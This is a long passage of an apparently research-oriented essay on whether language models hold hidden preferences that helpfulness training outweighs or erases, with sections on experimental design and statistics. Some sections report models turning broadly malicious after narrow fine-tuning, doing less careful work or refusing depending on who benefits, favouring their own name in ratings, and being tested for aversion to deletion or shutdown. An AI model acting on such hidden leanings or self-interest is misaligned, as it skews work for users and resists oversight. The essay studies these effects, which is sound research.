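This happens because models represent each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. DPO pushes the model in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so the subtraction removes much of the negative meaning they share. The remaining direction may be closer to "Yes" than to "No".

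Longer answers can have the same problem. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a test set of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. To prevent this, they scored each training pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers were, and left out the most similar pairs. This prevented the fall in refusals more effectively than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, a remedy other researchers had proposed.

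Displacement makes it harder to tell whether DPO has hidden or revealed a leaning. If a model became more careless in its work for charity B after a change in DPO training, an old leaning might have resurfaced, or training might have shifted probability from good answers to careless ones for reasons unrelated to any preference. Displacement could also remove an existing gap, which would look as if training had outweighed or erased a leaning. The log-odds formula is therefore a better guide to RLHF with a working penalty than to DPO in practice.

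### Exceptions to helpfulness

In Zhou and Ackerman's competition, models wrote worse for plainly harmful projects. If helpfulness overrode everything else on tasks done for a user, they would have written equally well for any sponsor.

A defender of the argument can reply that safety training probably created this exception. If training rewards a good proposal less when it would benefit a weapons project, the model's behaviour changes because of that lower reward, not because of a preference it already had. The experiment would then compare two trained tendencies and provide little evidence about whether helpfulness training outweighs an untrained preference.

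This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the case for a hidden leaning. If safety training also explains the weaker writing for very low-ranked policies, the results of the writing experiment can be explained without a leaning that existed before preference training. The argument could also become impossible to refute if its defenders say that every preference that affects behaviour was trained and that every preference that doesn't was outweighed. They can avoid this by stating in advance where they expect the pull towards helpfulness to be weak.

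Another exception is that Model C refused quiz questions more often when a low-ranked entity would benefit. The formula can accommodate this because helping someone in a competition might be cheating. The rewards for helping and for refusing could then be nearly equal, so a small leaning could decide whether the model refuses. The same reasoning does not explain why Model D refused more often for entities it ranked high.

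### OpenAI's helpful-assistant features

None of these experiments shows a tendency towards helpfulness suppressing another tendency. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) comes closer to showing this. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned to give bad advice on one narrow topic also becomes malicious on unrelated topics. OpenAI studied it in GPT-4o by comparing the model's internal activity before and after such fine-tuning.

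At each step, a model computes long lists of numbers, known as activations, that are hard to interpret directly. OpenAI used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to reconstruct activations by combining a few components, which OpenAI calls latents, from a very large set. Each latent corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and researchers can often work out what it represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with two million latents on activations from a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model.

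An earlier paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), examined the latents that became more active after the bad-advice training. The one that most strongly steered the original model towards misalignment responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. In the later experiment, OpenAI examined the 1,000 latents whose activity had fallen most. For each one, it added the latent's direction to the misaligned model's activations at every token, scaled to 0.4 times the median size of those activations. If this improved the model's answers, the latent could affect the misalignment and was not merely correlated with it.

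Several latents had this effect. Seven of the ten strongest relate to explanations, advice or answers to questions, which fits the idea of a helpful assistant. The other three respond to sad news, quotations in official announcements and formal documents, so not every latent that improved the answers is obviously linked to helpfulness.

The latent whose activity had fallen furthest also restored good behaviour best. Strengthening it brought both the misalignment score and the incoherence score below 1% in all the misaligned models, whereas strengthening any of the other latents that restored good behaviour made answers more incoherent. In conversations, this latent is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and it is the most active latent there. Strengthening it made answers read like clear, practical advice, and weakening it made them more whimsical and abstract. OpenAI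 therefore calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

The experiment shows that a harmful tendency can have almost no effect on behaviour while its cause remains in the model, which is roughly what outweighing would look like. Steering changes the activations during an answer but not the parameters, so whatever the bad-advice training had done to the parameters was still there.

However, the bad-advice training had made the assistant persona less active. By strengthening the persona again, OpenAI may have repaired part of that damage instead of outweighing a competing tendency that was still intact. OpenAI also used artificial steering, not helpfulness training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also restores good behaviour, but this alone does not show whether the toxic tendency was still present. Experiments that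 install a disposition and then continue training can test more directly whether it persists.

The misalignment is also only an analogy for a natural preference. Researchers knew it existed because they had induced it, and it was strong enough to change answers on many subjects. A preference for charity A would be an unplanned product of training that might never have influenced the model's work. Even if an assistant persona can suppress a strong trait that researchers induced, that doesn't mean it is suppressing a weak preference that nobody has shown to exist.

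OpenAI also tried the reverse intervention on the original model. Weakening the assistant latents that had restored good behaviour often caused little misalignment, but strengthening the toxic persona and related latents did make the model misaligned. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned persona latents drive misalignment and the assistant latents protect against it. If preferences work similarly, weakening helpfulness would reveal a bias towards charity A only if something in the model was already driving it to favour charity A in its work.

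## The argument that the preferences are only learned associations

Slama and colleagues' other explanation does not require a hidden leaning. If the preferences are associations that models learned from text, they could produce consistent rankings but weak effects on behaviour. The researchers suggest that strong effects may require something closer to deliberate evaluation. They favour this explanation, writing that their results "likely reflect learned associations from training data". But their tasks were simple and left little room for reasoning, so a model had few opportunities to pursue a preference deliberately.

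### Why a ranking requires less than careful work

If the web contains more praise for charity A, pretraining makes its name more likely after words such as "does the most good". Questions about impact and about where to donate can both be answered with a charity's name, so the association directly raises the probability of answering "A" to either.

The quiz answers depend on a passage that has nothing to do with either charity. To do better on the quiz when charity A gains, the model would have to connect a correct answer with money for charity A, and this prospect would have to make it more careful. A learned association could explain why the model rates charity A favourably, but it doesn't obviously explain why that rating would affect how carefully the model reads a passage.

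Learned associations would explain, without any effect from helpfulness training, why the rankings predicted advice so well and accuracy so poorly, and why the preferred outcomes in Zhou and Ackerman did not improve the writing.

One could object that people often put more effort into causes they support. A devoted supporter of charity A probably writes a better fundraising letter than someone who doesn't care about it. A model that learns to predict such letters might learn to write better on behalf of things people praise. The argument therefore holds only if this pattern is too weak in ordinary text, or too specific to texts like fundraising letters, to affect a quiz answer or an essay about bike lanes.

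### Preferences acquired from a few sentences

Models can acquire a preference from very little text. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which always exchange one for one. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B that people favour one of them, for example that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability and a fixed sum in one currency. Since the currencies have the same value, the currency of the fixed sum should not affect the choice.

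When the fixed sum was 10, 37.5% of the simulated participants followed the reported preference and took the sum only if it was in the popular currency. When the sum was 5, taking it meant giving up half the expected value, and 17.0% still followed the preference.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models only that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. This doesn't show that people like Tenits, because they may have chosen them only to get the larger number. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred in every reply that people preferred them.

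Yechiam and Tarabeih also studied loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Without any research to read, GPT-4o gave losses about 1.09 times the weight of gains. This ratio rose to 1.79 after the model read the abstract of a review that reported an average of 1.96 in people, and was 1.04 after it read the abstract of a reanalysis that reported 1.07. The prompt told the model to use only the information provided, so some of this effect comes from following that instruction. But in another experiment, which didn't include that instruction, a fictitious study of 43 people influenced the models about as much as one of 10,583.

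These results show that a model can adopt a preference from reports of what people choose, even when the reports give no good reason for it. They don't show that the charity rankings arose this way. The reports were in the prompt, whereas a model learns associations from a vast number of documents in pretraining. The researchers also measured which option the models chose, not how well the models worked.

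### Gaps between principles and choices

If a preference guides behaviour, it should show in particular cases as well as in answers to general questions. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) tested this in *Alignment Revisited* with 23 general questions, each matched with several scenarios. They asked each question in ten wordings to estimate how often a model favours a principle, then counted how often its choices in the scenarios fitted that principle. The difference between the two proportions is 0 if they match and 1 if the model reverses completely. It averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because it gave neutral replies to about 84% of the general questions.

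In one case, GPT-4.1 agreed that people put physical attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner. It chose the more attractive of two women when answering as a man called Peter, but the man with the higher income when answering as Kate. It attributed Kate's choice to compatibility and did not mention gender, although the scenarios were otherwise the same.

Some of these gaps are not real contradictions. The question about partners concerns what people in general do, and a model can answer it correctly while giving Kate different tastes. Similarly, GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five, and it would steer a car into one person to save five, but not into two. Gu and colleagues count its refusal to hit two people as a departure from the principle, but the general question was only about one life. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) adds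 that when a question permits only two answers, the responses reflect other influences as well as genuine preferences, so the size of such a gap depends partly on how researchers ask.

A comparison with economic games avoids some of these problems. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions, then used those preferences to predict play in the final round of each game, when the models had no later decisions to plan for. The predictions differed most consistently from actual play in how much money the models earned for themselves. Preferences estimated from questions can therefore predict even a simple choice with a stated payoff poorly.

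### Trade-offs that few models make consistently

Someone who dislikes an outcome will usually give up more to avoid it as it gets worse. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tests for this pattern with a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, with the stated goal of getting as many as possible. In most versions, picking 3 also brings something the model might want to avoid, such as deletion, shutdown or more human oversight, at an intensity from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 brings free time. The model played 50 times at each intensity. At intensity 0 nothing happens, so a model that still avoids 3 may be reacting to the word "deletion" rather than to the prospect of being deleted.

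The researchers tested eight models with six kinds of outcome, for 48 combinations. In 23 of them, the outcome's intensity had a statistically significant relationship with the model's choices. But only five of the 48, or 10.4%, met their standard for a coherent preference, in which choices adapt to intensity or change at a threshold. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 8.3%.) In 26 combinations, they detected no trade-off.

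Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current models lack unified preference structures. This fits the association argument, but a model with an outweighed preference might behave the same way. The prompt includes an instruction to maximise points, and a model that strongly tends to follow instructions would pick 3 whether or not it had some aversion to deletion. The outcomes also concern the model itself, and a model without a consistent attitude towards its own deletion could still have one towards charities.

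### More coherent preferences in larger models

The main evidence against treating the rankings as a collection of accidental associations comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a model in which the value of each outcome $a$ varies around an average $m_a$ with variance $v_a$:

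$$\Pr(a\text{ over }b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_a-m_b}{\sqrt{v_a+v_b}}\right)$$

The left side is the probability that the language model chooses $a$ over $b$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. This formula fitted the choices of larger models better, and those choices also contradicted each other less. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models.

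Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that models develop value systems and do not merely repeat opinions from their training data, but coherence alone doesn't establish that. According to the formula, a model chooses $a$ over $b$ more than half the time exactly when $m_a$ is greater than $m_b$, so its majority choices can't form a cycle. This holds even if $m_a$ only measures how favourably people write about $a$. A larger model may just have learned a more accurate average of what people have written. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that larger models have similar preferences because they share pretraining data.

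Two other results are harder to explain by praise for particular names. First, larger models valued a gamble closer to the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, the value they placed on a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the weighted average for the individual candidates. Second, in 20 two-step scenarios, larger models valued a starting situation more in line with its likely outcomes. This match disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

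A defender of the association argument could reply that text already contains these patterns. People who praise a party's candidates tend to praise the party, and they praise many things because of what those things usually lead to. This reply is plausible, but accepting it means giving up the simplest version of the argument, in which each name is separately associated with praise or blame. The models' evaluations also depend on how outcomes are related.

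These are still evaluations, however. To see whether models use their preferences in freer decisions, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting in a particular museum the model would save from a fire. More than 60% of the time, the largest models named the option they valued most. As with donation advice, the answer is a choice between named things, and no outcome depends on how well the model works.

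*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) goes further by having twenty models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. The models tended to avoid obscene questions and questions about particular regions, and more capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles. These preferences do affect what a model does next, but a model could choose between tasks in this way without ever doing an assigned task less well because of who benefits.

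Slama and colleagues leave open how scale bears on the association explanation. As models get larger, associations might affect their behaviour more, or the models might rank things more coherently without acting any differently.

### From word associations to recommendations

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* tests more directly whether associations affect decisions. In its word-association task, a model receives a list of positive and negative words and writes one of two names after each. When accessed through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly put their own names beside positive words and a competitor's beside negative ones. GPT-4o favoured itself over Gemini about 98% of the time.

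When the researchers used OpenAI's programming interface instead, GPT-4o's preference fell to chance. The programming interface lacks the website's hidden instruction that identifies the model as ChatGPT. When the researchers added a line telling GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it favoured its own name over Gemini's 94% of the time. When they told it that it was Gemini, this figure fell to 0.2%. Models even favoured Kingo, a model that doesn't exist, when told that they were Kingo. These preferences can't come only from what people have written about each name. The models seem to associate good qualities with whichever model they take themselves to be.

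The researchers then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice on decisions that appeared to have consequences: hiring a marketing manager, assessing security software and using a medical chatbot in a hospital. The job candidate had praised one language model and dismissed another, and the software and the chatbot each ran on one of the models. Each tested model answered four rating questions, with 240 queries per condition. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the tested model rated the option connected with the model it had been told it was significantly higher.

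When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, for example, it rated the candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 on a seven-point scale and the one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When it was told it was Gemini, it rated them at 5.05 and 5.12. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point, but they were quite consistent because the models' ratings varied so little. On a measure of how often one rating would be higher than the other, the option connected with the assigned identity scored 65.6%. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased barely changed this in the six variants where the researchers tried them.

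The associations therefore affected recommendations, even though nobody asked which language model was better. Praise for ChatGPT was only one detail about a job candidate, yet it affected her rating. This result counts against the idea that an association influences only answers about the name itself. It does not show that a model works harder for whatever it associates with good qualities, because a rating is an evaluation.

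### Three meanings of "shallow"

Slama and colleagues call the preferences in their second explanation "shallow learned associations". "Shallow" can mean at least three things here:

- **Easily changed by wording:** a different question or a single added line changes the preference.
- **Absent from action:** the preference affects what the model says about a thing but not what it does.
- **Insensitive to consequences:** the model's behaviour depends on which name appears in the prompt, not on what will happen to the thing named.

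A preference can be shallow in one sense but not in others. A lawyer would have argued for the other side if it had hired her, but she works hard for her client and changes her approach if it starts to harm him. Her loyalty is easy to change, but it guides her work and responds to consequences. A man may have the same favourite composer for forty years without ever going to a concert. His preference is stable but has little effect on what he does.

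The preferences in these experiments also differ in these respects.

| Preference | Wording | Behaviour | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by impact (Slama and colleagues) | Almost the same with two ways of asking | Strong effect on advice, little on accuracy | Not tested separately from the name |
| Ranking of outcomes (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*) | Consistent across many choices | No reliable effect on writing | Promising a preferred outcome did not improve writing |
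| Preference for itself (*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*) | One line can reverse it | Affects ratings of people and products | Not tested separately from the name |
| Preference for a currency (Yechiam and Tarabeih) | A few sentences create it | Affects choices between sums of money | Weaker when following it costs more |

The association explanation depends mainly on the last column. A learned association, as defined at the start, does not steer action towards outcomes, but it can be very stable if millions of documents support it, so the consistent rankings are no evidence against the explanation. A preference that one line in the prompt can reverse could still steer a model's work while that line is there, so the reversals in the self-preference experiments are little evidence of whether the preference is only an association.

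### Why small effects on accuracy fit both explanations

The beneficiary's name could affect quiz accuracy even if the preferences are only learned associations. The name is part of the prompt, and every word in a prompt can slightly change the probabilities of the words that follow, so the effect doesn't have to involve the donation.

For example, a name with unpleasant associations might make a model slightly more likely to answer "no". Suppose the name changes 3% of all answers from "yes" to "no", and "yes" was correct for 60% of those questions. Then 60% of these answers were right before the change and 40% are right after it, so overall accuracy falls by 0.6 percentage points. This is as large as the difference in accuracy between Model C's least and most preferred entities. The model would have become less accurate without being less careful or tending to deprive the entity of money.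 One could look for this effect by comparing how often a model answers "yes" for each entity.

Model D was slightly less accurate for entities it ranked high. The association explanation can also account for this result, since fame and other properties of a name could affect accuracy too.

This flexibility is also a weakness. If a name can raise or lower accuracy for many reasons, the explanation fits almost any small difference, just as the claim that helpfulness outweighs a preference fits almost any missing effect. A gap of half a percentage point could come from a partly suppressed preference or from a learned association.

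Larger effects would not by themselves favour the outweighing explanation. *Value Leakage* reports that models' persistence in a task depends on who receives the resulting donation, and persistence is a much closer measure of effort than a rating is. But a recipient's unpleasant name could also make a model more likely to stop early, whatever the donation would achieve. The association explanation would be hard to defend if the name stayed the same and the model's behaviour changed with the consequence. For example, a model that is careful when its success helps charity A might become careless when its success would cost charity A money.

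## What each explanation predicts and what must be measured

A finished model with a consistent ranking and a tiny accuracy gap fits both explanations. The explanations predict different results when researchers strengthen or weaken helpfulness training, so a test needs several copies of one model, each given helpfulness training of a different strength.

Such a test should also allow for erasure and for a preference that post-training created. The table gives the predictions for all four explanations. Helpfulness "takes no side" when the answers are equally useful to the user.

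| Explanation | Preference effect as helpfulness training grows | Effect when that training is weakened again | Effect where helpfulness takes no side | Stability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outweighing | Shrinks in percentage points but, in the ideal case, stays constant in log-odds | Returns in percentage points | Clearly visible | Stable |
| Erasure | Shrinks in percentage points and in log-odds | Does not return | Absent from the finished model | May fade, or survive as an association |
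| Learned association | Small or absent at every strength, and tied to the name, not the consequence | Changes little | Appears in choices between names, not in work towards an outcome | Stable, and already present in the base model |
| Created by post-training | Absent at first, then may grow | Shrinks | May appear in the finished model but not in the base model | Appears or changes during post-training |

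In the earlier example of ideal training, the accuracy gap almost disappeared while the log-odds gap stayed the same. Researchers who recorded only percentage points would see the gap shrink under both outweighing and erasure.

A constant gap in log-odds would not prove outweighing either, because ideal training would also preserve any influence of the name. The experiment therefore needs the reversed condition, in which a correct answer costs charity A money. A preference for charity A should then make the model less accurate, whereas the influence of the name alone should stay the same.

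To tell whether a disposition has been outweighed or erased, researchers have to weaken the pull towards helpfulness in the finished model. Testing an earlier copy isn't enough, because it may still have a disposition that later training erased.

If only part of a preference effect returns, training may have erased some of the disposition and outweighed the rest. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) describes models trained with DPO on one objective and then another. On a dataset with separate helpful and harmless subsets, the later training partly degraded what the model had learned first. On another dataset, where the preference signal for harmlessness was much stronger, harmlessness remained stable.

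### Eliciting the ranking from every copy

Researchers should first measure the ranking in every copy. If post-training changed the ranking, the finished model's favourite may not have been the base model's. It is worth calculating the preference effect twice, once with each copy's own ranking and once with the finished model's.

Eliciting a ranking in two ways helps show whether it is more than a product of the question format. Slama and colleagues used pairwise choices and a single ranked list, but a copy of the model with little helpfulness training may be unable to produce the list. Their pairwise prompt is easier to adapt because it ends with the start of an answer, "The [entity] with the most positive impact is:", which a base model can continue without following any instruction.

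Researchers who have access to the model's probabilities don't need the model to write a usable answer. They can compare how likely each charity's name is to come next, with the pair in both orders. Some names are more likely in any text, so researchers should make the same comparison after a neutral sentence, such as one that asks which charity appears first in a directory, and subtract the result. A few solved examples on unrelated topics, such as which of two rivers is longer, can show the model what kind of answer to give.

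The second method could present each charity alone and compare the probabilities that the text continues with "a great deal of good" or "very little good". If the two methods rank the charities similarly at one strength but produce unrelated rankings at another, the preference effect at the second strength is hard to interpret.

The alphabetical test that Slama and colleagues ran is a useful check, because a copy that fails it may have a preference that the method can't detect. Researchers should test the strongest copy with the same method that works for the weakest, because otherwise a change of method could look like a change of preference.

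Researchers comparing results across studies should also check how each study defines training strength. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports the reciprocal of the coefficient in OpenAI's DPO service as β, so a larger β means stronger training there, whereas in the formulas earlier, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

### Measuring competence separately

Helpfulness training may make a model better at the task, or just better at giving answers in the requested form. Either improvement could change the accuracy gap even if the model's preferences stayed the same. Each copy should therefore also answer the questions without the competition or the charity.

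Slama and colleagues included this control and another in which the user needs the prize money to support his family. The second control measures the effect of high stakes without a named beneficiary. It would also help to ask weaker copies who receives the money if the answer is correct. A copy that can't answer this correctly has probably not connected its answer to the donation, so equal accuracy for both charities would be weak evidence about its preferences.

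Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, scored the same answers from one model to school mathematics problems twice, using different rules for extracting the final answer. Accuracy was 23.2% with one rule and 56.6% with the other. Copies with little helpfulness training probably give more untidy answers, so researchers should report how many answers they could not score and check that this number does not depend on the charity.

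### An incentive known to work

Every copy should also face an incentive that is known to change performance, because a preferred charity can't improve a copy's work if nothing in the prompt can. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used the appeal for effort this way. Essays written after the appeal won 84.0% of decided comparisons, but translations won only 61.8%, so an effect of preference would be easier to detect in essays.

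An appeal may not work on a quiz, because the models already seem to do their best on such tests. Instructing a copy to answer some questions wrongly would at least show that it can lower its accuracy. Slama and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did this when told to.

But both are instructions, and a model could obey them without responding to consequences. The harmful projects in the writing competition are a better control in this respect, but the reaction to them probably comes from safety training and may also vary along the training-strength series. Zhou and Ackerman found no attractive outcome that reliably improved the writing, so no control yet matches the predicted effect exactly.

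### Separating preference from decision noise

Suppose one copy chooses charity A over charity B 62% of the time and a more heavily trained copy does so 88% of the time. The second copy may have a stronger preference, or it may have the same preference and choose more consistently.

Axel Abels and colleagues developed a way to estimate both together in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, published in October 2026. For a single choice with no later rounds, their model reduces to

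$$P(a)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{\kappa u_a}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\kappa u_{a'}}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability of choosing option $a$, $u_a$ is the value of that option according to the fitted preferences, and $n$ is the number of options. The precision $\kappa$ describes how closely choices follow the values. The lapse rate $\varepsilon$ is the share of choices that ignore the values altogether and fall on every option equally often. (The paper uses β for precision, which has nothing to do with the β in training.)

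If charity A's value is 0.5 higher than the other charity's and there are no lapses, the model chooses A 62% of the time with a precision of 1 and 88% of the time with a precision of 4, even though its preference is the same in both cases. With a lapse rate of 20%, the 88% would fall to about 80%.

The absolute size of a preference can't be measured from choices alone, because doubling every value and halving the precision leaves every choice probability unchanged. Abels and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the weights on money, equality and the environment to add up to one, using the absolute value of the equality weight. The exchange rate between outcomes, such as how much money a model gives up for one unit of environmental benefit, is still meaningful.

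Researchers could apply the same idea to charities by offering a choice between $100 for charity A and varying amounts for charity B. If a copy chooses each side half the time when charity B would receive $150, its choices weight a dollar for charity A 1.5 times as heavily as a dollar for charity B. With noisier choices, the share going to charity B would rise more gradually as the amount increased, but it would still reach half at $150. Comparing this exchange rate across copies is therefore safer than comparing how often they choose charity A.

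Estimating noise also requires repeating identical questions. Abels and colleagues tested three language models in three economic games, with 500 scenarios per game. They ran 100 of the scenarios ten times to measure how much choices varied, and the other 400 once to cover more situations. Their full model for the games also allows for limited planning, discounting of later rewards and a tendency to repeat the previous move.

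They then gave the models personas with known priorities and tested how well the fitted model predicted choices in scenarios it had not seen. It predicted them better than a version that fixed the preferences at the persona's priorities and fitted only the noise and planning, and better than one that fitted the preferences but assumed nearly perfect decisions. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that other divisions between preference and noise may fit the same choices, so better prediction does not prove that this division is correct.

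Without a persona, all three models weighted their own and their partner's earnings about equally in the separate preference questions, but gave their partner's earnings almost no weight in the games. An exchange rate measured with simple questions about donations may therefore not apply to a quiz or an essay.

A model's beliefs can also be mistaken for its preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied medical decisions in which a model can diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. A model that diagnoses readily may consider a missed illness very bad, or it may just think the illness is likely. They therefore asked the model for the probability of illness in a separate conversation before estimating the relative weight it gives each error. A charity experiment could similarly ask how likely the donation is to happen.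 A copy that thinks the donation has a 2% chance of happening might be equally careful for both charities even if it strongly prefers one.

Yamin and colleagues also report that all the models they tested struggled to describe the costs that best explained their own decisions. That is a good reason not to replace these measurements with asking the model how much it cares.

### How many answers a test needs

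The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and 80% power, the number of independent answers per group is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $d$ is the difference to detect. For 0.6 percentage points at 89% accuracy, this is 7.84 × 0.196 / 0.000036, or about 43,000 answers per group. Equivalently, the smallest difference a test can detect with this power is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference.

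The agentic tests by Slama and colleagues were far smaller. Half of each model's runs were for preferred entities and half for dispreferred ones, so each group had 1,325 runs on GAIA and 400 on Cybench.

| Benchmark | Runs per group | Smallest detectable difference at a 50% success rate | At a 90% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 1,325 | 5.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Cybench | 400 | 9.9 points | 5.9 points |

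At a 50% success rate, detecting an effect of 0.6 points would require about 109,000 independent runs per group. The lack of a significant difference on these benchmarks therefore doesn't rule out an effect several times larger than Model C's in the quiz.

Even the figures in the table depend on the runs being independent, but the 1,325 runs consist of 53 tasks, each repeated five times for each of five entities. A model that solves a task once will often solve it again, so the repeats add less information than new tasks would. Because both groups contain the same tasks, differences in difficulty largely cancel out. But if a preference affects only some kinds of work, 53 tasks are a small sample for estimating its average effect, and 16 are a very small one.

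The number of names also limits how small an effect the test can detect. Suppose names change accuracy for reasons unrelated to preference, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With five names per group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of at least 0.63 points, however often the model repeats the tasks, and the smallest detectable effect is about 1.8 points. With 36 names per group, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.7 points. Adding names would therefore sometimes be a better use of the budget than adding runs.

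#### Comparing answers to the same question

The quiz uses the same questions for every entity, so researchers can compare the answers given for two charities question by question. The number of questions they need depends on how often exactly one of the two answers is correct. If this happens for 4% of questions, detecting a difference of 0.6 percentage points in accuracy takes about 8,700 questions, each answered once for each charity. If it happens for 12%, the median in Singh's collection of 1,707 model comparisons, it takes about 26,000.

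Changing a charity's name probably alters fewer answers than the model compression Singh studied, but random sampling adds further disagreements. Slama and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, at which a model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

Singh also shows that a small average difference can hide many changed answers. Two compressed versions of one model differed in accuracy by 0.58 percentage points, almost the same as Model C's gap. Yet 9.1% of the answers changed from correct to wrong between the versions, and 8.5% from wrong to correct. In a preference experiment, researchers should report both kinds of change as well as the difference in accuracy. Many changes in both directions would suggest that the name affects answers generally, whereas a preference should mostly change them in one direction.

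#### Comparing strengths of training

The predictions concern changes in the gap, which are harder to detect than the gap itself. To show that a gap has fallen from 0.6 points to 0.3, researchers must estimate two gaps and detect a difference half as large. The first doubles the variance, and so the number of answers needed, and the second quadruples that number. At 89% accuracy, the experiment would need about 340,000 independent answers per group at each strength. An experiment on natural preferences would need far fewer answers if it used a task with a larger preference effect, or a measure that captures more than whether each answer is right or wrong.

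### Testing for the absence of an effect

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small. With enough data, though, even an effect too small to matter can be statistically distinguished from chance, as it would be in the experiment with more than 11,000 paired trials that *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes.

Researchers use equivalence testing to check whether an effect is smaller than the smallest size that would matter. They choose that size, called the margin, before the experiment, say half a percentage point. They then run two one-sided tests. The first tests the hypothesis that the effect is at or above the positive margin, and the second tests the hypothesis that it is at or below the negative margin. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level, the researchers conclude that the effect lies between the two margins. This is equivalent to requiring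 the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between them.

The association explanation predicts little or no preference effect at any strength. Outweighing, in the ideal case, predicts that the log-odds gap does not change as training grows. In either case, failing to detect an effect or change would not confirm the prediction unless the experiment could also rule out one large enough to matter.

The margin needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of three points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. For preferences, one could set the margin as a fraction of the effect of the appeal for effort. In the writing competition, a quarter of that effect would be about 6.7 percentage points above or below an even split of wins.

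By that standard, the preferred outcomes in the competition had a negligible effect on average. The 95% interval implies a 90% interval of roughly 49.1% to 53.3%, which is inside the limits of 43.3% and 56.7%. But Zhou and Ackerman did not set this margin in advance, and a smaller one might be appropriate if even slightly worse work for some beneficiaries is unacceptable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes equivalence from an "exclusion bound", a limit calculated from the data afterwards, which rules out larger effects but doesn't show that smaller ones are unimportant.

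The agentic tests can't narrowly bound the difference in success rates between the two groups. Even if both groups had succeeded in exactly 50% of runs, the 90% interval for the difference would have extended 3.2 points in each direction on GAIA and 5.8 on Cybench, assuming independent runs.

We also can't infer much about long tasks from bounds on single answers. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes 60.5% of such tasks, while one that succeeds 98.5% of the time completes 47.0%, so a half-point difference per step becomes a difference of more than 13 points over the whole task.

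Singh's formula underestimates the number of questions an equivalence test needs. It is meant to give 80% power when the true difference is zero, and it uses the same 0.84 as the formula above. The correct value is 1.28, because chance can push the estimate past the margin in either direction. With 0.84, the test succeeds only 60% of the time. For a margin of two points on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, Singh's requirement of 2,164 questions should be about 3,000. In the quiz, a margin of half a point would require about 13,700 questions if exactly one of the two answers were correct on 4% of questions.

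### Analysing log-odds question by question

If researchers average accuracy for each charity and then convert it to log-odds, outweighing can look like erasure. Suppose two copies of a model answer the same two questions, and the log-odds of a correct answer are always 0.6 higher when charity A gains.

| Copy | Charity that gains | Accuracy on question 1 | Accuracy on question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
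| Less certain | A | 78.6% | 33.2% | 55.9% |
| Less certain | B | 66.8% | 21.4% | 44.1% |
| More certain | A | 96.4% | 6.3% | 51.4% |
| More certain | B | 93.7% | 3.6% | 48.6% |

The more certain copy is usually right about question 1 and usually wrong about question 2. The gap in log-odds is 0.6 on each question for both copies, but when it is calculated from the averages, it falls from 0.47 in the less certain copy to 0.11 in the more certain one. So if helpfulness training makes a model more certain of both its right and wrong answers, a preference measured from the averages will seem to be disappearing when it isn't.

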